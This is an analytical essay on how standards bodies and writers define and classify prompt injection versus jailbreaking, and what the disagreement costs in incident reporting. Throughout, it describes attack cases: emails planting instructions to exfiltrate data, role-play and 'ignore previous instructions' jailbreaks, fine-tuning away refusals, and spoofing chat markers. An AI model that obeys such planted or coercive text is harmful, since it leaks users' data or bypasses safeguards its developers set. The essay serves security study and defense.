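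At first, OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. According to an early version of its *LLM01* entry, this attack occurs when a malicious user "overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt". Under this definition, a user who got forbidden advice from a model with no system prompt would not have jailbroken it.

In OWASP's second edition, dated 18 November 2024, jailbreaking became a form of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. It defines jailbreaking as an attack in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols "entirely". Taken literally, that word is too strong, since many jailbreaks produce one forbidden answer while the model still refuses other forbidden requests.

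OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August. According to Respan, OWASP now treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. The new edition came out more than sixteen months after NIST stopped treating all jailbreaks as prompt injections, so OWASP had time to make the same change but did not.

OWASP's classification follows from its definition of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives the current definition as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. A developer who trains or instructs a model to refuse a request does not intend it to comply, so any prompt that gets past the refusal counts as a prompt injection. SC Media's example is a user who asks a chatbot to ignore its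 safety guardrails, which most people would call an attempted jailbreak.

This reasoning is consistent, but OWASP defines prompt injection by its result, whereas NIST defines it by the weakness the attacker exploits. OWASP does recognise that weakness in its 2026 entry, where it explains that models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the method that keeps commands and data apart in a database. But under OWASP's definition, an attack doesn't have to exploit this weakness to count as prompt injection.

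OWASP's definition doesn't require an attacker either. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the input can come from a legitimate user. The office notice that makes a translation model answer in capital letters is therefore a prompt injection by OWASP's definition, but an accident by NIST's, because there was no attacker.

OWASP has also suggested different remedies for jailbreaking and prompt injection. *OWASP LLM01 --- Prompt Injection*, a June 2026 copy of the 2025 entry, states that preventing jailbreaks requires updates to the model's training. An application designer who buys access to someone else's model usually can't make those updates. OWASP's broad heading of prompt injection therefore covers some problems the designer can work on and others that are mostly the model developer's responsibility.

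### What OWASP's incident counts measure

The 2026 ranking was the first to draw on incident records as well as a vote by practitioners. Respan reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incident records counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters.

By incident count alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of OWASP's top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the counts also depend on how OWASP sorted the incidents. Suppose a prompt injection in a stranger's email makes an assistant delete files. The assistant could do this because it had more power than it needed, which OWASP lists separately as "Excessive Agency". If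 a database entry records only the deletion, the incident would count toward that category and not toward prompt injection.

A low count is especially surprising under OWASP's definition, which includes jailbreaks, because people have published many jailbreaks since 2022. The count is probably low because a vulnerability database records faults in particular products, and few people report a successful role-play prompt as a product fault. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how often jailbreaking or prompt injection succeeds.

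### MITRE ATLAS: two entries that overlap

MITRE is a nonprofit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Its Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07, is a catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an operation. *ATLAS* arranges these actions by tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. For example, an attacker may achieve the tactic "Initial Access" through prompt injection.

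MITRE gives prompt injection the code AML.T0051 and jailbreaking the code AML.T0054. Its D3FEND website, a catalogue of defensive methods, reproduces both entries.

In MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an attacker writes malicious prompts that make a model "act in unintended ways". MITRE adds that these prompts are often meant to make the model ignore its original instructions, but "often" means that this isn't a requirement. The entry has three forms:

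- Direct injection comes from a user of the model. MITRE's *Direct* includes misusing the model itself, for instance to generate harmful content.
- Indirect injection reaches the model through a separate channel such as a database or website. MITRE's *Indirect* notes that the prompt may be hidden from the user, who may also be the target.
- Triggered injection depends on an action by the user or an event in the system. NIST has no matching category, and would probably class many of these attacks as indirect prompt injection.

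MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* describes an attacker who gets a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour or guardrails and produce output it should withhold. The attacker can do this with prompts or by changing the model's parameters. MITRE's examples include fine-tuning a model to refuse less, editing parts of it, and removing the safety mechanisms around it.

MITRE gives prompt injection and jailbreaking separate codes, but their definitions overlap. A user who gets forbidden advice through role-play has made the model act in an unintended way and produce harmful content, so the attack fits direct injection. It also fits jailbreaking, since MITRE lists role-play as a jailbreak strategy. Every jailbreak carried out through a malicious prompt seems to meet MITRE's definition of prompt injection, and only jailbreaks that alter the model or its safety mechanisms clearly fall outside it. This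 overlap makes MITRE's position closer to OWASP's than the separate codes suggest.

MITRE's first example of a jailbreak strategy is telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Goodside's translation example used the same trick, but it would not be a jailbreak in ATLAS because it did not bypass any safety rule.

MITRE seems to have rewritten its jailbreak entry during 2026. An unofficial copy from April, insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, has different text under the same code and sorts jailbreaks by whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Both versions include retraining, so MITRE probably intends the term to cover it.

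ATLAS is better for recording an attack in stages. Suppose an email assistant has safety training against sending passwords to outsiders. A stranger's email gives it new instructions, then uses a fictional scenario to overcome its refusal. With ATLAS, an investigator can record the emailed instructions as indirect prompt injection and the use of the fictional scenario as jailbreaking. The jailbreaking label doesn't fit NIST's glossary definition, which requires the attack to come from the system's primary user.

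MITRE is less consistent about tactics. Its jailbreak entry links jailbreaking to "Defense Evasion", in the sense of evading the model's own guardrails. But the catalogue's general definition of that tactic describes an attacker trying to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, which doesn't fit a user who openly argues a chatbot out of a refusal.

### Where the schemes put a retrained model

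ATLAS, NIST and OWASP differ in how they classify downloading an open model and training it to stop refusing requests. ATLAS counts this as jailbreaking, while NIST classes the method as fine-tuning circumvention instead. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 edition covers fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour under "Data and Model Poisoning" (LLM05).

Each choice makes some sense. MITRE looks at the result, a model that answers forbidden requests, while OWASP looks at when the interference happened, during training. But OWASP's term, "poisoning", suggests that someone has corrupted a model other people rely on, which doesn't describe a person who retrains a private copy for their own use. The term fits much better if that person then publishes the copy as the original.

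OWASP has also reclassified theft of a system prompt, which its early entry included under direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition listed it as "System Prompt Leakage", and the 2026 edition widened that category to "Hidden Context Exposure" (LLM08), which also covers retrieved policies and descriptions of tools. An attacker may still use prompt injection (LLM01) to get the text, so a tester could reasonably report the fault as LLM01, LLM08 or both.

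### Articles for practitioners

IBM separates the two terms more firmly. Its *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls jailbreaking and prompt injection "ultimately two distinct techniques", though it explains that an attacker can use a prompt injection to jailbreak a model and can use jailbreaking to help a prompt injection succeed. This is compatible with NIST's glossary, under which one attack can also be both.

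IBM supports its warning about prompt injection by noting that prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list. But OWASP's category includes jailbreaks, which IBM treats as separate, so the ranking can't show where practitioners would have placed prompt injection in IBM's narrower sense.

Real Python, a tutorial site for programmers, uses almost the same words as NIST. Its glossary defines prompt injection by "the concatenation of untrusted input" with a more trusted party's prompt. It calls jailbreaking and prompt injection overlapping categories, and notes that OWASP instead treats one as a type of the other.

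Real Python and NIST give different reasons why jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. According to Real Python, they overlap because text planted by an attacker can also contain a jailbreak. In NIST's glossary, the two overlap only in attacks by users. A reader could therefore learn NIST's definition of prompt injection from Real Python and still use "jailbreak" in a sense that NIST excludes.

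### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaking.

The Act can still cover prompt injection. Its list sets out what security measures must include where appropriate, so it isn't exhaustive. Screening job applicants is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is trying to alter the screening software's output. The attack could also count as model evasion, which the Act describes as input designed to make a model "make a mistake".

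It is less clear whether the Article covers jailbreaking. A correct answer to a forbidden question isn't obviously a mistake, and a user with permission to use the system may not be an unauthorised third party. A supplier could argue that the Article requires protection against the instruction hidden in the CV, but not against a recruiter who uses prompts to get forbidden advice from the same software. Regulators might well reject that reading, since the wording is ambiguous.

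The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### How the definitions compare

| Body | Date | Relation between the terms | Can someone other than the user carry out a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, glossary | March 2025 | Overlapping | No |
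| OWASP, early entry | Before the 2025 edition | Jailbreaking is another name for direct prompt injection | No |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | November 2024 | Jailbreaking is a subset of prompt injection | Not specified |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | August 2026 | Jailbreaking is a subset of direct prompt injection | Only through the user's means of access |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026 | Separate entries that overlap | Yes |
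| IBM | Undated | Distinct techniques that can be combined | Not specified |
| Real Python | Undated | Overlapping | Planted text can contain a jailbreak |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2024 | Neither term appears | Not applicable |

Respan's summary of OWASP's 2026 edition describes direct injection as input from a user or "someone with the user's access path". That would presumably include a thief who has stolen the user's password, but not a stranger who sends an email.

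### How far NIST's terms have spread

Other organisations refer to NIST more often than they use its definitions. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that its new Top 10 included expanded mappings to other frameworks, such as NIST and MITRE ATLAS. A mapping matches headings in one scheme to headings in another without requiring either body to change its definitions, and OWASP kept its own.

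The announcement also mentions only "NIST", without naming a document. NIST publishes several frameworks that a security team might want to connect to OWASP's list, including the AI Risk Management Framework and its general cybersecurity guidance. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the attack taxonomy in particular has been influential.

OWASP has also released a separate "crosswalk", which its *Resources Library* describes as linking 51 generative AI vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in established frameworks. This should help a company that has already organised its security around one framework see which of its existing measures apply. The links don't establish that the terms mean the same thing, because a control can be relevant to two risks even if their definitions differ.

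NIST's unfinished revision makes an exact mapping harder. OWASP's LLM01 covers both attacks by users and attacks through outside material, so it would need at least two of NIST's codes, .018 and .015. The index still uses the old label "Prompt Injection" for .018, which fits OWASP's broad category quite well, so a mapping based on the index would look accurate. A mapping based on the glossary would have to leave out many jailbreaks. ATLAS, by contrast, has a jailbreak entry with no counterpart in NIST's index.

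ATLAS labels many techniques as applying to predictive, generative or agentic AI. The first two labels match NIST's classes, which suggests some shared vocabulary, but both terms were common before NIST used them. Real Python nearly copies NIST's definition, which is much stronger evidence of adoption, although a programming tutorial has no authority over how companies report incidents.

Commercial tools may matter more for everyday use of these terms. Respan labels the faults its testing tool finds with OWASP and ATLAS identifiers, and doesn't mention NIST's codes. One supplier can't represent a whole market, but its choice shows that a tester could do this work without NIST's terms.

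### What the disagreement costs

Suppose a supplier records 100 successful attacks in a year, with these invented figures:

- In 50, users get forbidden advice through role-play that defeats the model's safety training.
- In 20, users override a safety rule in the system prompt.
- In 10, users override the instructions of a translation tool to make it print nonsense.
- In 15, strangers plant instructions in emails to steal private messages.
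- In 5, people retrain downloaded copies of the model so that it stops refusing.

The supplier would report very different totals under the three schemes:

| Scheme | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 glossary | 45 | 70 |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | 95 | 70 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 95 | 75 |

The columns can't be added together because some attacks appear in both. The jailbreak totals are close only because the example has few retrained models and no emails that break a safety rule.

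Comparing one year with the next carries a larger risk. If the supplier improves its safety training and role-play attacks fall from 50 to 10, the prompt injection total falls from 95 to 55 under OWASP's definition. A customer might conclude that the email assistant is much safer, but there are still 15 email attacks. Under NIST's glossary, the prompt injection total would stay at 45 and the jailbreak total would fall from 70 to 30, which reflects the change more fairly.

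OWASP's separate lists also make attack reports harder to compare. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers a model that acts through tools and remembers earlier sessions. An assistant that reads and forwards email is close to this boundary, so one team might report an attack on it under the LLM list and another team under the agentic list. A customer who compared only reports under the LLM list would miss some of the attacks.

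Respan recommends recording the edition as well as the code, because OWASP renumbers its risks. LLM06 meant "Excessive Agency" in 2025 but means "Unbounded Consumption", the uncontrolled use of computing resources, in 2026. The edition also matters for LLM01, even though its number and name have never changed, because an old report may use "jailbreaking" for any direct prompt injection. Respan also advises testers to report untested categories as untested. For LLM01, they should also report which attacks within the category they did not test, because a tester who tried only role-play has learned very little about attacks through hostile email.

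## The arguments for and against keeping the two terms apart

Willison argued for separate terms on 5 March 2024, in a blog post called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". He admitted that the confusion might already be too common to correct, since words get their meaning from use, but he tried anyway because he thought it led people to ignore a serious danger.

The dispute is partly about which attacks people should call by which name, and partly about whether the systems have one kind of vulnerability or two. People could agree that there are two and still call both "prompt injection".

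### Willison's argument

Willison didn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model.
2. If nothing has joined trusted and untrusted text, the attack isn't prompt injection.
3. A jailbreak usually does no worse than embarrass the company behind the model, but a prompt injection can steal data or take unauthorised actions.
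4. A product that detects known jailbreaks may miss a prompt injection.
5. People who think the attacks are the same judge prompt injection by the harm that jailbreaks do, and so dismiss it.

He concludes that people should keep the terms apart.

The first two premises are definitions, and the first is worded slightly too narrowly. Willison wrote of "untrusted user input" joined to a prompt from the application's developer. Read strictly, this excludes the email attack, where the hostile text comes from a stranger rather than the user, although an attack of that kind was his main example. In June 2025 he described the problem as mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context, which covers hostile text from either source.

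The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Willison called the usual harm from jailbreaking a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into writing something embarrassing and publishes a picture of it. The worst case he could think of was a model helping a user commit a crime the user could not have managed alone, such as making napalm, and he had not heard of a real example. His example of prompt injection resembled the attack on the office worker. A stranger emails a personal assistant to ask for the latest sales figures, and the assistant sends them.

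He also conceded that prompt injection does little harm in an application with no private data and no tools, such as a translation program that starts talking like a pirate. The stakes therefore depend on what the application can do, and some prompt injections are less serious than some jailbreaks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts jailbreaking a level above direct prompt injection in a table of attack classes. The table lists the scope of direct injection as a single output and the scope of jailbreaking as a whole session.

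Later events suggest he underestimated jailbreaking. The classifiers that Anthropic described in February 2025 were aimed partly at preventing harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, and in June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two models. In August 2026, Willison (2026) himself described a paper in which researchers used jailbreaking to extract a model's private reasoning, which AI companies return to developers in encrypted form. The researchers passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbroke the weaker model into printing it. The attack stopped working after they reported it.

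None of this shows that a jailbreak has enabled a serious crime, but the third premise now holds only in a weaker form. Either attack can be trivial or grave, depending on what the application can reach in a prompt injection or what the model's restrictions protect in a jailbreak.

Willison illustrated the fourth premise with an example but did not test it. A filter trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe that the user presents as a story his grandmother used to tell. The same filter might let through an instruction to forward the sales figures, because it contains nothing forbidden and would be legitimate if the mailbox's owner had typed it. Buyers can't easily check for this gap, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, because some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they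 mean.

The evidence for the fifth premise is anecdotal. Willison had seen people dismiss prompt injection because they wanted models without safety filters, which sometimes block innocent questions. His example is a question about how to "kill" processes on a web server, which means stopping programs. In 2025 he added that developers often ignore prompt injection because they don't think it is their problem if a model embarrasses its maker.

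This is plausible, but developers can dismiss prompt injection for other reasons. Willison (2024) records that when researchers reported the theft of users' documents through a hostile web page, Writer.com at first replied that it wasn't a security issue. The company reasoned that real customer accounts could not reach websites, and better terminology would not have corrected that reasoning.

### Schulhoff's change of mind

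Sander Schulhoff had published the opposite view before he adopted Willison's. He had run HackAPrompt, a public competition in which thousands of people attacked language models, and had written a prize-winning paper about it in 2023. On 4 February 2024, Schulhoff (2024) explained in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service. He had therefore considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection.

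A conversation on X changed Schulhoff's mind. Riley Goodside posted a new attack that used invisible text, and Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks, asked whether it was really prompt injection. Goodside explained the difference, and Pliny replied that he had been using a definition from the AI security company Lakera. Willison then said he disagreed with that definition, and Schulhoff says this comment made the difference clear to him. A diagram by Kai Greshake also helped. Willison later pointed out that the HackAPrompt paper contained the same kind of mistake, and Schulhoff agreed.

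Schulhoff read Willison's blog, spoke to Goodside and to Preamble, and went through hundreds of papers and posts before settling on the paper's definition, though he joked that he had made it up because he couldn't find a good one. Some of the papers conflated the terms and others defined them in conflicting ways, so he chose what looked like the consensus. His account suggests that NIST's 2024 classification, which also treated jailbreaking as a subset, reflected a common view at the time more than a mistake by NIST.

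Schulhoff illustrated his new view with two ways of getting a model to threaten a president. In the first, a website asks visitors to describe their personality and inserts the answer into a prompt that asks for a book recommendation. A visitor enters an instruction to write the threat instead. This is prompt injection, which he now defined as "overriding original instructions in the prompt with special untrusted input". In the second, someone asks a chatbot with no system prompt for the threat. There are no original instructions to override, so if the model complies, the user has jailbroken it.

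His examples are clearer than his new definition of jailbreaking, "getting a GenAI model to do or say unintended things through prompting". The visitor to the book website also fits this definition. Taken literally, it makes every successful prompt injection a jailbreak, which is the reverse of his old mistake.

He also left malicious intent out of both definitions. MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge, contains many questions about sexuality that some commercial models resist answering, and researchers may need to jailbreak those models to score them fairly. NIST's 2025 definition doesn't require malicious intent either.

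Ten months later, Schulhoff rewrote the article for his training company, Learn Prompting. *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) defines jailbreaking as coercing a model "without any developer instructions". This removes the overlap but is too narrow, because ChatGPT has a system prompt and the article gives the DAN role-play in ChatGPT as an example of a jailbreak. Elsewhere, Schulhoff makes the safer claim that jailbreaking "doesn't necessarily" involve overriding instructions. He also writes that both attacks can generally cause the same harms, such as hate speech and instructions for bombs, so he accepted Willison's distinction without relying on Willison's argument about stakes.

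### Who drew the distinction first

Willison's own notes show that he was distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking by 8 December 2023. He complained that day that a guide from Meta mentioned prompt injection only once and incorrectly described it as an attempt "to circumvent content restrictions". He was objecting to the confusion of prompt injection with jailbreaking, though he did not use the word "jailbreaking". He criticised NIST on 6 January 2024, two months before the post usually credited with making the distinction. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, an article by Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, is therefore wrong to say that he first made the distinction in 2024.

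Others also separated the terms. In November 2023, Willison recommended a lecture in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treated jailbreaking, prompt injection and data poisoning as separate items under security. Goodside had explained the difference to Pliny in the exchange on X before Willison joined in. Schulhoff's article came out a month before Willison's.

Willison's criterion of joined text dates from September 2022, and it already implied that an attack on a model on its own was not prompt injection. But ChatGPT did not exist yet and people had not begun to talk about jailbreaking chatbots, so he had no second term to distinguish from prompt injection. In March 2024 he set out the whole argument in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

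### The case for one term

Many writers merge the terms without arguing for it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, introduces prompt injection and jailbreaking as one class of attack, designed to override either a model's intended prompt or its built-in safety rules. It calls them closely related and often overlapping. Pillar Security prefers to separate the terms but gives two reasons for grouping them: both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input, and a single category is simpler.

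A stronger version of that reason is that in both cases the model receives a sequence of tokens containing a request it ought to reject, and it complies. Whether the rule against complying came from training or from a system prompt may be an incidental engineering choice. Suppose the furniture shop stops telling its chatbot to discuss only furniture and instead fine-tunes the model to refuse other subjects. A customer types the same words as before and gets the same love poem, but under Willison's criterion the attack is no longer a prompt injection. A security team could reasonably doubt that it needs separate terms for the two attacks.

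The techniques also overlap. Willison accepts that an attacker can sometimes jailbreak a model through prompt injection, and that automatically generated jailbreak strings can break defences against prompt injection. Ye and colleagues traced some attacks of both kinds to the same "role confusion", in which a model mistakes who wrote a piece of text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also used the same families of automated search to attack defences of both types, in a paper that Willison reviewed in November 2025.

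Pure jailbreaks, which overcome only a model's training, are also uncommon in deployed products, because nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, which may contain many of its safety rules. Willison's own example is ChatGPT's image generator, whose restrictions OpenAI wrote largely into the prompt. An investigator who sees only the conversation often can't tell whether a user overcame the training, the prompt or both.

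The last argument against keeping the terms apart is about usage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that people frequently use them interchangeably, and OWASP's list, which many companies follow, puts jailbreaks under prompt injection. A definition that most readers don't share will mislead them even if it is logical, and Willison concedes much of this.

### Replies to the case for one term

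The phrase "a request it ought to reject" covers requests that should be rejected for two different reasons. A model should refuse to explain how to make napalm because of what the request asks for, and usually no matter who is asking. It should refuse to forward the sales figures only because the request came from a stranger, and it should comply if the office worker asks for the same thing. Safety training that teaches a model which requests are dangerous gives it no reason to suspect the stranger's request, and a list of forbidden subjects that included sales figures would block the office worker too.

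This reply works best for indirect prompt injection. It works less well for the furniture shop, where the customer is the only person making requests and the rule concerns content, so the case for using one term is strong there. Where the rule is stored still matters to the engineer who has to fix the problem, because the shop can rewrite its own prompt but may be unable to retrain someone else's model. But for a chatbot with no tools and no outside documents, there is little difference between a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak, and a user would hardly notice it.

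Under NIST's glossary, a jailbreak doesn't count as a prompt injection merely because the chatbot has a system prompt, since that prompt may be generic and forbid nothing. Even if every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot involved joined text, not every prompt injection would be a jailbreak, because some, like the stranger's email, break no safety rule.

Shared techniques are also weak evidence for merging the terms. Role-play and strange strings of characters can make a model more likely to comply, and an attacker can use them for almost any purpose. Defenders need to know about the overlap, but they can't infer from it what an attacker wanted or whom the attack harmed.

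Usage is also less settled than supporters of one term suggest, because people who build agents have narrowed the meaning of "prompt injection". In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, used it for instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources. Google had defined it in much the same way in a paper on agent security that Willison discussed in June 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, referred to pop-ups and hidden text in an agent's surroundings. None of these descriptions would naturally include a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal, and they barely include a user who attacks a translation tool. "Prompt injection" therefore has a broad sense in OWASP's list and a sense among agent developers that is narrower than even Willison's.

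### A route and a goal

A third group of writers holds that "prompt injection" describes how an attack works and "jailbreak" describes its purpose, so a single attack can be both.

*Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), a blog post by a researcher who had worked on defences against jailbreaking, defines prompt injection as a technique for attacking applications and jailbreaking as one of the goals an attacker might have. The researcher looked into the distinction after someone on Hacker News confused the terms while discussing the researcher's paper. The post's short definition is helpful, but it can suggest that every jailbreak uses prompt injection, which is untrue when the target is a bare model.

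*SoK* (October 2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, draws the distinction most carefully. It defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and its goal, content that the model was trained to refuse. It defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides an instruction from the application or the user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. If there is no such instruction to override, the attack is not an injection, "however it is phrased".

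The two definitions give four combinations:

| | The attack overrides a trusted instruction | There is no trusted instruction to override |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants content that the model was trained to refuse | Both: a user overrides a chatbot's system prompt to get forbidden advice | Jailbreak only: a user gets the napalm story from a model with no system prompt |
| The attacker wants something else | Prompt injection only: a translation tool writes computer code, or a support bot recommends a competitor | Neither: a user gets a bare model to repeat personal data that nothing forbids it to repeat |

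Under this scheme, *SoK* excludes collections of harmful requests that testers send to models with no application rules, because there are no rules for those requests to override. It includes methods that began in jailbreak research, such as invented personas, bans on the usual words of refusal, and meaningless strings of characters, if attackers also use them for prompt injection. *SoK* therefore treats the two attacks as distinct while acknowledging that their techniques overlap.

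NIST's 2025 glossary has nearly the same structure, but under its definition only the primary user can carry out a jailbreak, and bypassing restrictions written into a system prompt also counts as one. A customer who gets the furniture shop's chatbot to write the love poem has therefore jailbroken it under NIST's definition, but not under the one in *SoK*.

Willison is closer to this position than his title suggests. He wrote that one can sometimes jailbreak a model using prompt injection, which makes sense only if a single attack can be both. He argues that the terms have different meanings, not that they apply to entirely separate sets of attacks. Readers who take him to mean that every attack has exactly one correct name attribute to him an argument that is easier to refute than his own.

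### Other places to draw the line

Several papers separate the attacks by goal alone. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) cites Willison for the claim that prompt injections differ from jailbreaks in their "end goal". Willison did argue that the consequences differ, but he defines prompt injection by the joining of trusted and untrusted text, whatever the attacker wants. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* also treats the objective as the critical distinction. By its account, prompt injection hijacks an application's task, while jailbreaking bypasses safety rules to produce content that violates a policy. It adds that the two often compound, because an agent that follows an injected instruction may then use its tools unsafely.

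Separating the terms by the attacker's goal is difficult when planted text asks for forbidden content. If text on a web page gets someone's assistant to write hate speech, the attack has the goal of a jailbreak but is delivered as an indirect prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoids this problem, perhaps by accident, because its definitions allow an attack to be both. It first attributes the difference to the adversary's objective, but then defines prompt injection by the joining of trusted and untrusted content.

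*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) proposes another test, under which a jailbreak leaves the model's original prompts unchanged. But a direct prompt injection usually does too. The visitor to the book website can only add text after the designer's instruction. The test may instead refer to the combined prompt, but every user message changes that.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* argues for defining the two terms by stages of an attack. It compares attacks on AI applications to malware campaigns, in which an intruder first gets into a network and then gains greater powers. Prompt injection provides the initial access by placing the attacker's instructions in the model's context. Jailbreaking is the later step of privilege escalation, which gets past a boundary that would otherwise block the unwanted behaviour. A planted text can do both, since a prompt injection may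 contain a jailbreak.

Unlike the other definitions, this one accounts for the fact that a model may not follow an instruction placed in its context. But it is awkward as a general definition. An ordinary chatbot user already has access to the context, so his jailbreak has no real first stage. The stranger who wants the sales figures may need no second stage if the assistant has permission to send email and the request looks harmless. The stages are more useful for reconstructing a long attack on an agent than for classifying a single prompt.

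In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (August 2026), Jeremy McHugh of Preamble proposes describing attacks by seven parts: carrier, delivery vector, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation, payload and return channel. He wants labels to follow the attacker's intent, such as which tools the attacker is trying to reach, because a model can turn many different wordings into the same action. In this scheme, simple jailbreak methods are restricted cases that use only some of the parts. For example, a user who wants forbidden advice doesn't need a hidden return channel, because the answer appears on his own screen.

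This again supports grouping the attacks into one family, this time because of their structure. Analysts can use the shared set of parts to compare attacks that have different names, but shared parts do not establish that the attacks exploit the same weakness.

### The drift of the word

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has become more pessimistic about it. In March 2024 he compared coining a term to releasing free software, because both need maintenance afterwards, and he thought he had not maintained "prompt injection" well enough. In June 2025 he wrote that the term had become detached from its original meaning and that many people took it to mean "injecting prompts" into a model.

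Two months later, Willison (2025) offered an explanation in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. He observed that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking it up, and stop there if a meaning seems obvious. He had expected everyone to think of SQL injection, but many people had never heard of it and assumed that prompt injection meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. He had written a post to explain the difference, but he said "nobody read that either".

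Willison chose his next term, the "lethal trifecta", so that people couldn't guess its meaning and would, he hopes, look it up. It refers to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An application with all three is open to data theft. Developers can check for these properties without settling the dispute over what to call the attack. However, the term covers less than "prompt injection" does, because prompt injection can do damage without stealing anything.

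Supporters of a single term have a good deal of evidence from usage, and Willison has supplied some of it. A writer can't assume readers will understand "prompt injection" in his sense. "Indirect prompt injection" is safer, because people on both sides use it for instructions planted in outside material.

### Whether there are two vulnerabilities

One way to test whether jailbreaking and prompt injection rely on the same weakness is to remove the weakness behind one and see whether the other still works. A change in how people use either term can't settle the question.

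Nobody can jailbreak a model without safety filters, in Willison's sense, because it has no filter to defeat. Some of his readers wanted uncensored models of this kind. But if the owner of such a model connects it to her mailbox, a stranger's email can still make it forward her messages, which is prompt injection. Conversely, users can jailbreak a model that has no application around it, as Wei and colleagues did with Claude v1.3.

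One argument for keeping the terms apart is that a complete defense against one attack would not be enough to stop the other. A model that correctly identified who wrote each piece of text, and followed instructions only from its designer and user, would resist prompt injection through a stranger's email. But a user asking for forbidden advice would still be a legitimate source of instructions, so the model would have to judge that request by its content. A model that never produced forbidden content would resist jailbreaking, but an injected instruction could still make it send sales figures to a stranger, because sales figures are not forbidden content.

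These cases are a strong argument for treating the two as separate vulnerabilities, regardless of how much harm either attack does. The research on role confusion complicates that argument. Some users jailbreak a model by writing text that resembles its private reasoning, and a model that could reliably identify who wrote each piece of text would resist these attacks. The first imagined cure would therefore prevent some jailbreaks as well as the prompt injections. It would not help against a user who asks for a story about napalm without disguising who is speaking.

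## Hard cases that test the definitions

The definitions agree about the stranger who steals an office worker's mail but disagree about less typical attacks. The seven cases below test four definitions and show where each has problems. NIST's 2024 definition and OWASP's both count every jailbreak as a prompt injection. NIST's 2025 definition and Willison's both require a prompt injection to involve untrusted text joined to a trusted prompt, but NIST reserves "jailbreak" for attacks by the primary user, while Willison reserves it for attacks on a model's own safety filters.

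### Case 1: a user jailbreaks a bare model

A user disguises a forbidden request as role-play, sends it to a model with no system prompt, and gets an answer. Wei and colleagues attacked Claude v1.3 in a similar way.

The classification depends on the attack's route, because the user's text is not combined with a trusted prompt. Under Willison's rule and NIST's 2025 rule, the attack is only a jailbreak. Under the broader definition in NIST (2024), it is also a prompt injection.

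OWASP's rule also gives both names, but its wording fits awkwardly. As Infosecurity Magazine reports it, the definition concerns what "the application developer did not intend", and a bare model has no application, so "developer" has to mean the company that trained the model. SC Media's paraphrase avoids this problem by covering any prompt that changes a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", without specifying whose intentions count.

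A model without a system prompt may still have trusted text around it. Chat software usually wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking. Willison (2024) discussed a warning from Andrej Karpathy that many programs convert the characters that spell a marker into a real marker, even in untrusted text. A user could then make his own message appear to end and someone else's appear to begin. Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, and the comparison holds unusually well here because programmers can fix the fault by encoding the typed characters as ordinary text. If a user got forbidden advice this way, Willison's criterion would arguably make it a prompt injection even without a system prompt, since the markers are trusted text. It is less clear that the markers count as a "prompt" in NIST's 2025 sense.

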